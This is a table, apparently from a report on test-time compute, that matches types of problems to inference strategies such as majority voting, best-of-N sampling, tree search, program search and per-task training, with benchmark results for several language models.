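| The question is easy but contains distracting detail | Single-pass generation with short reasoning | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 80–90% on simple counting as its reasoning grew |
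| The output is open-ended writing | Single-pass generation, or several drafts for a person to choose from | Answers can't be compared by voting, and language-model judges share many errors |
| Answers are short and comparable, and the right one is the most common | Repeated sampling with majority voting | R1 rose from 79.8% to 86.7% on AIME 2024, but voting backfired on most very hard science questions for two small models |
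| The model is sometimes right and a good check exists for finished answers | Repeated sampling with best-of-N | GPT-5.4 nano rose from 67.0% to 76.4% on real software bugs |
| Solutions are long, early steps decide the outcome, and a verifier can judge unfinished work | Tree search | Budget-aware search beat repeated sampling by 0.7 to 3.3 points on mathematics, while ordinary tree search did slightly worse than sampling |
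| A program can express the solution, and running it gives an exact score | Program search | Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, and AlphaEvolve improved on about 20% of more than 50 open mathematical problems |
| A few solved examples show an unfamiliar rule, and the weights are available | Per-task training on the examples | Training alone raised the ARChitects' model from 18.3% to 44.5% on ARC-AGI-1 |
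| No solved examples exist, but a program gives a score that rises gradually | Search combined with per-task training on the model's own attempts | TTT-Discover cut the runtime of matrix code to 1,203 microseconds, against 2,061 for the same search without training |
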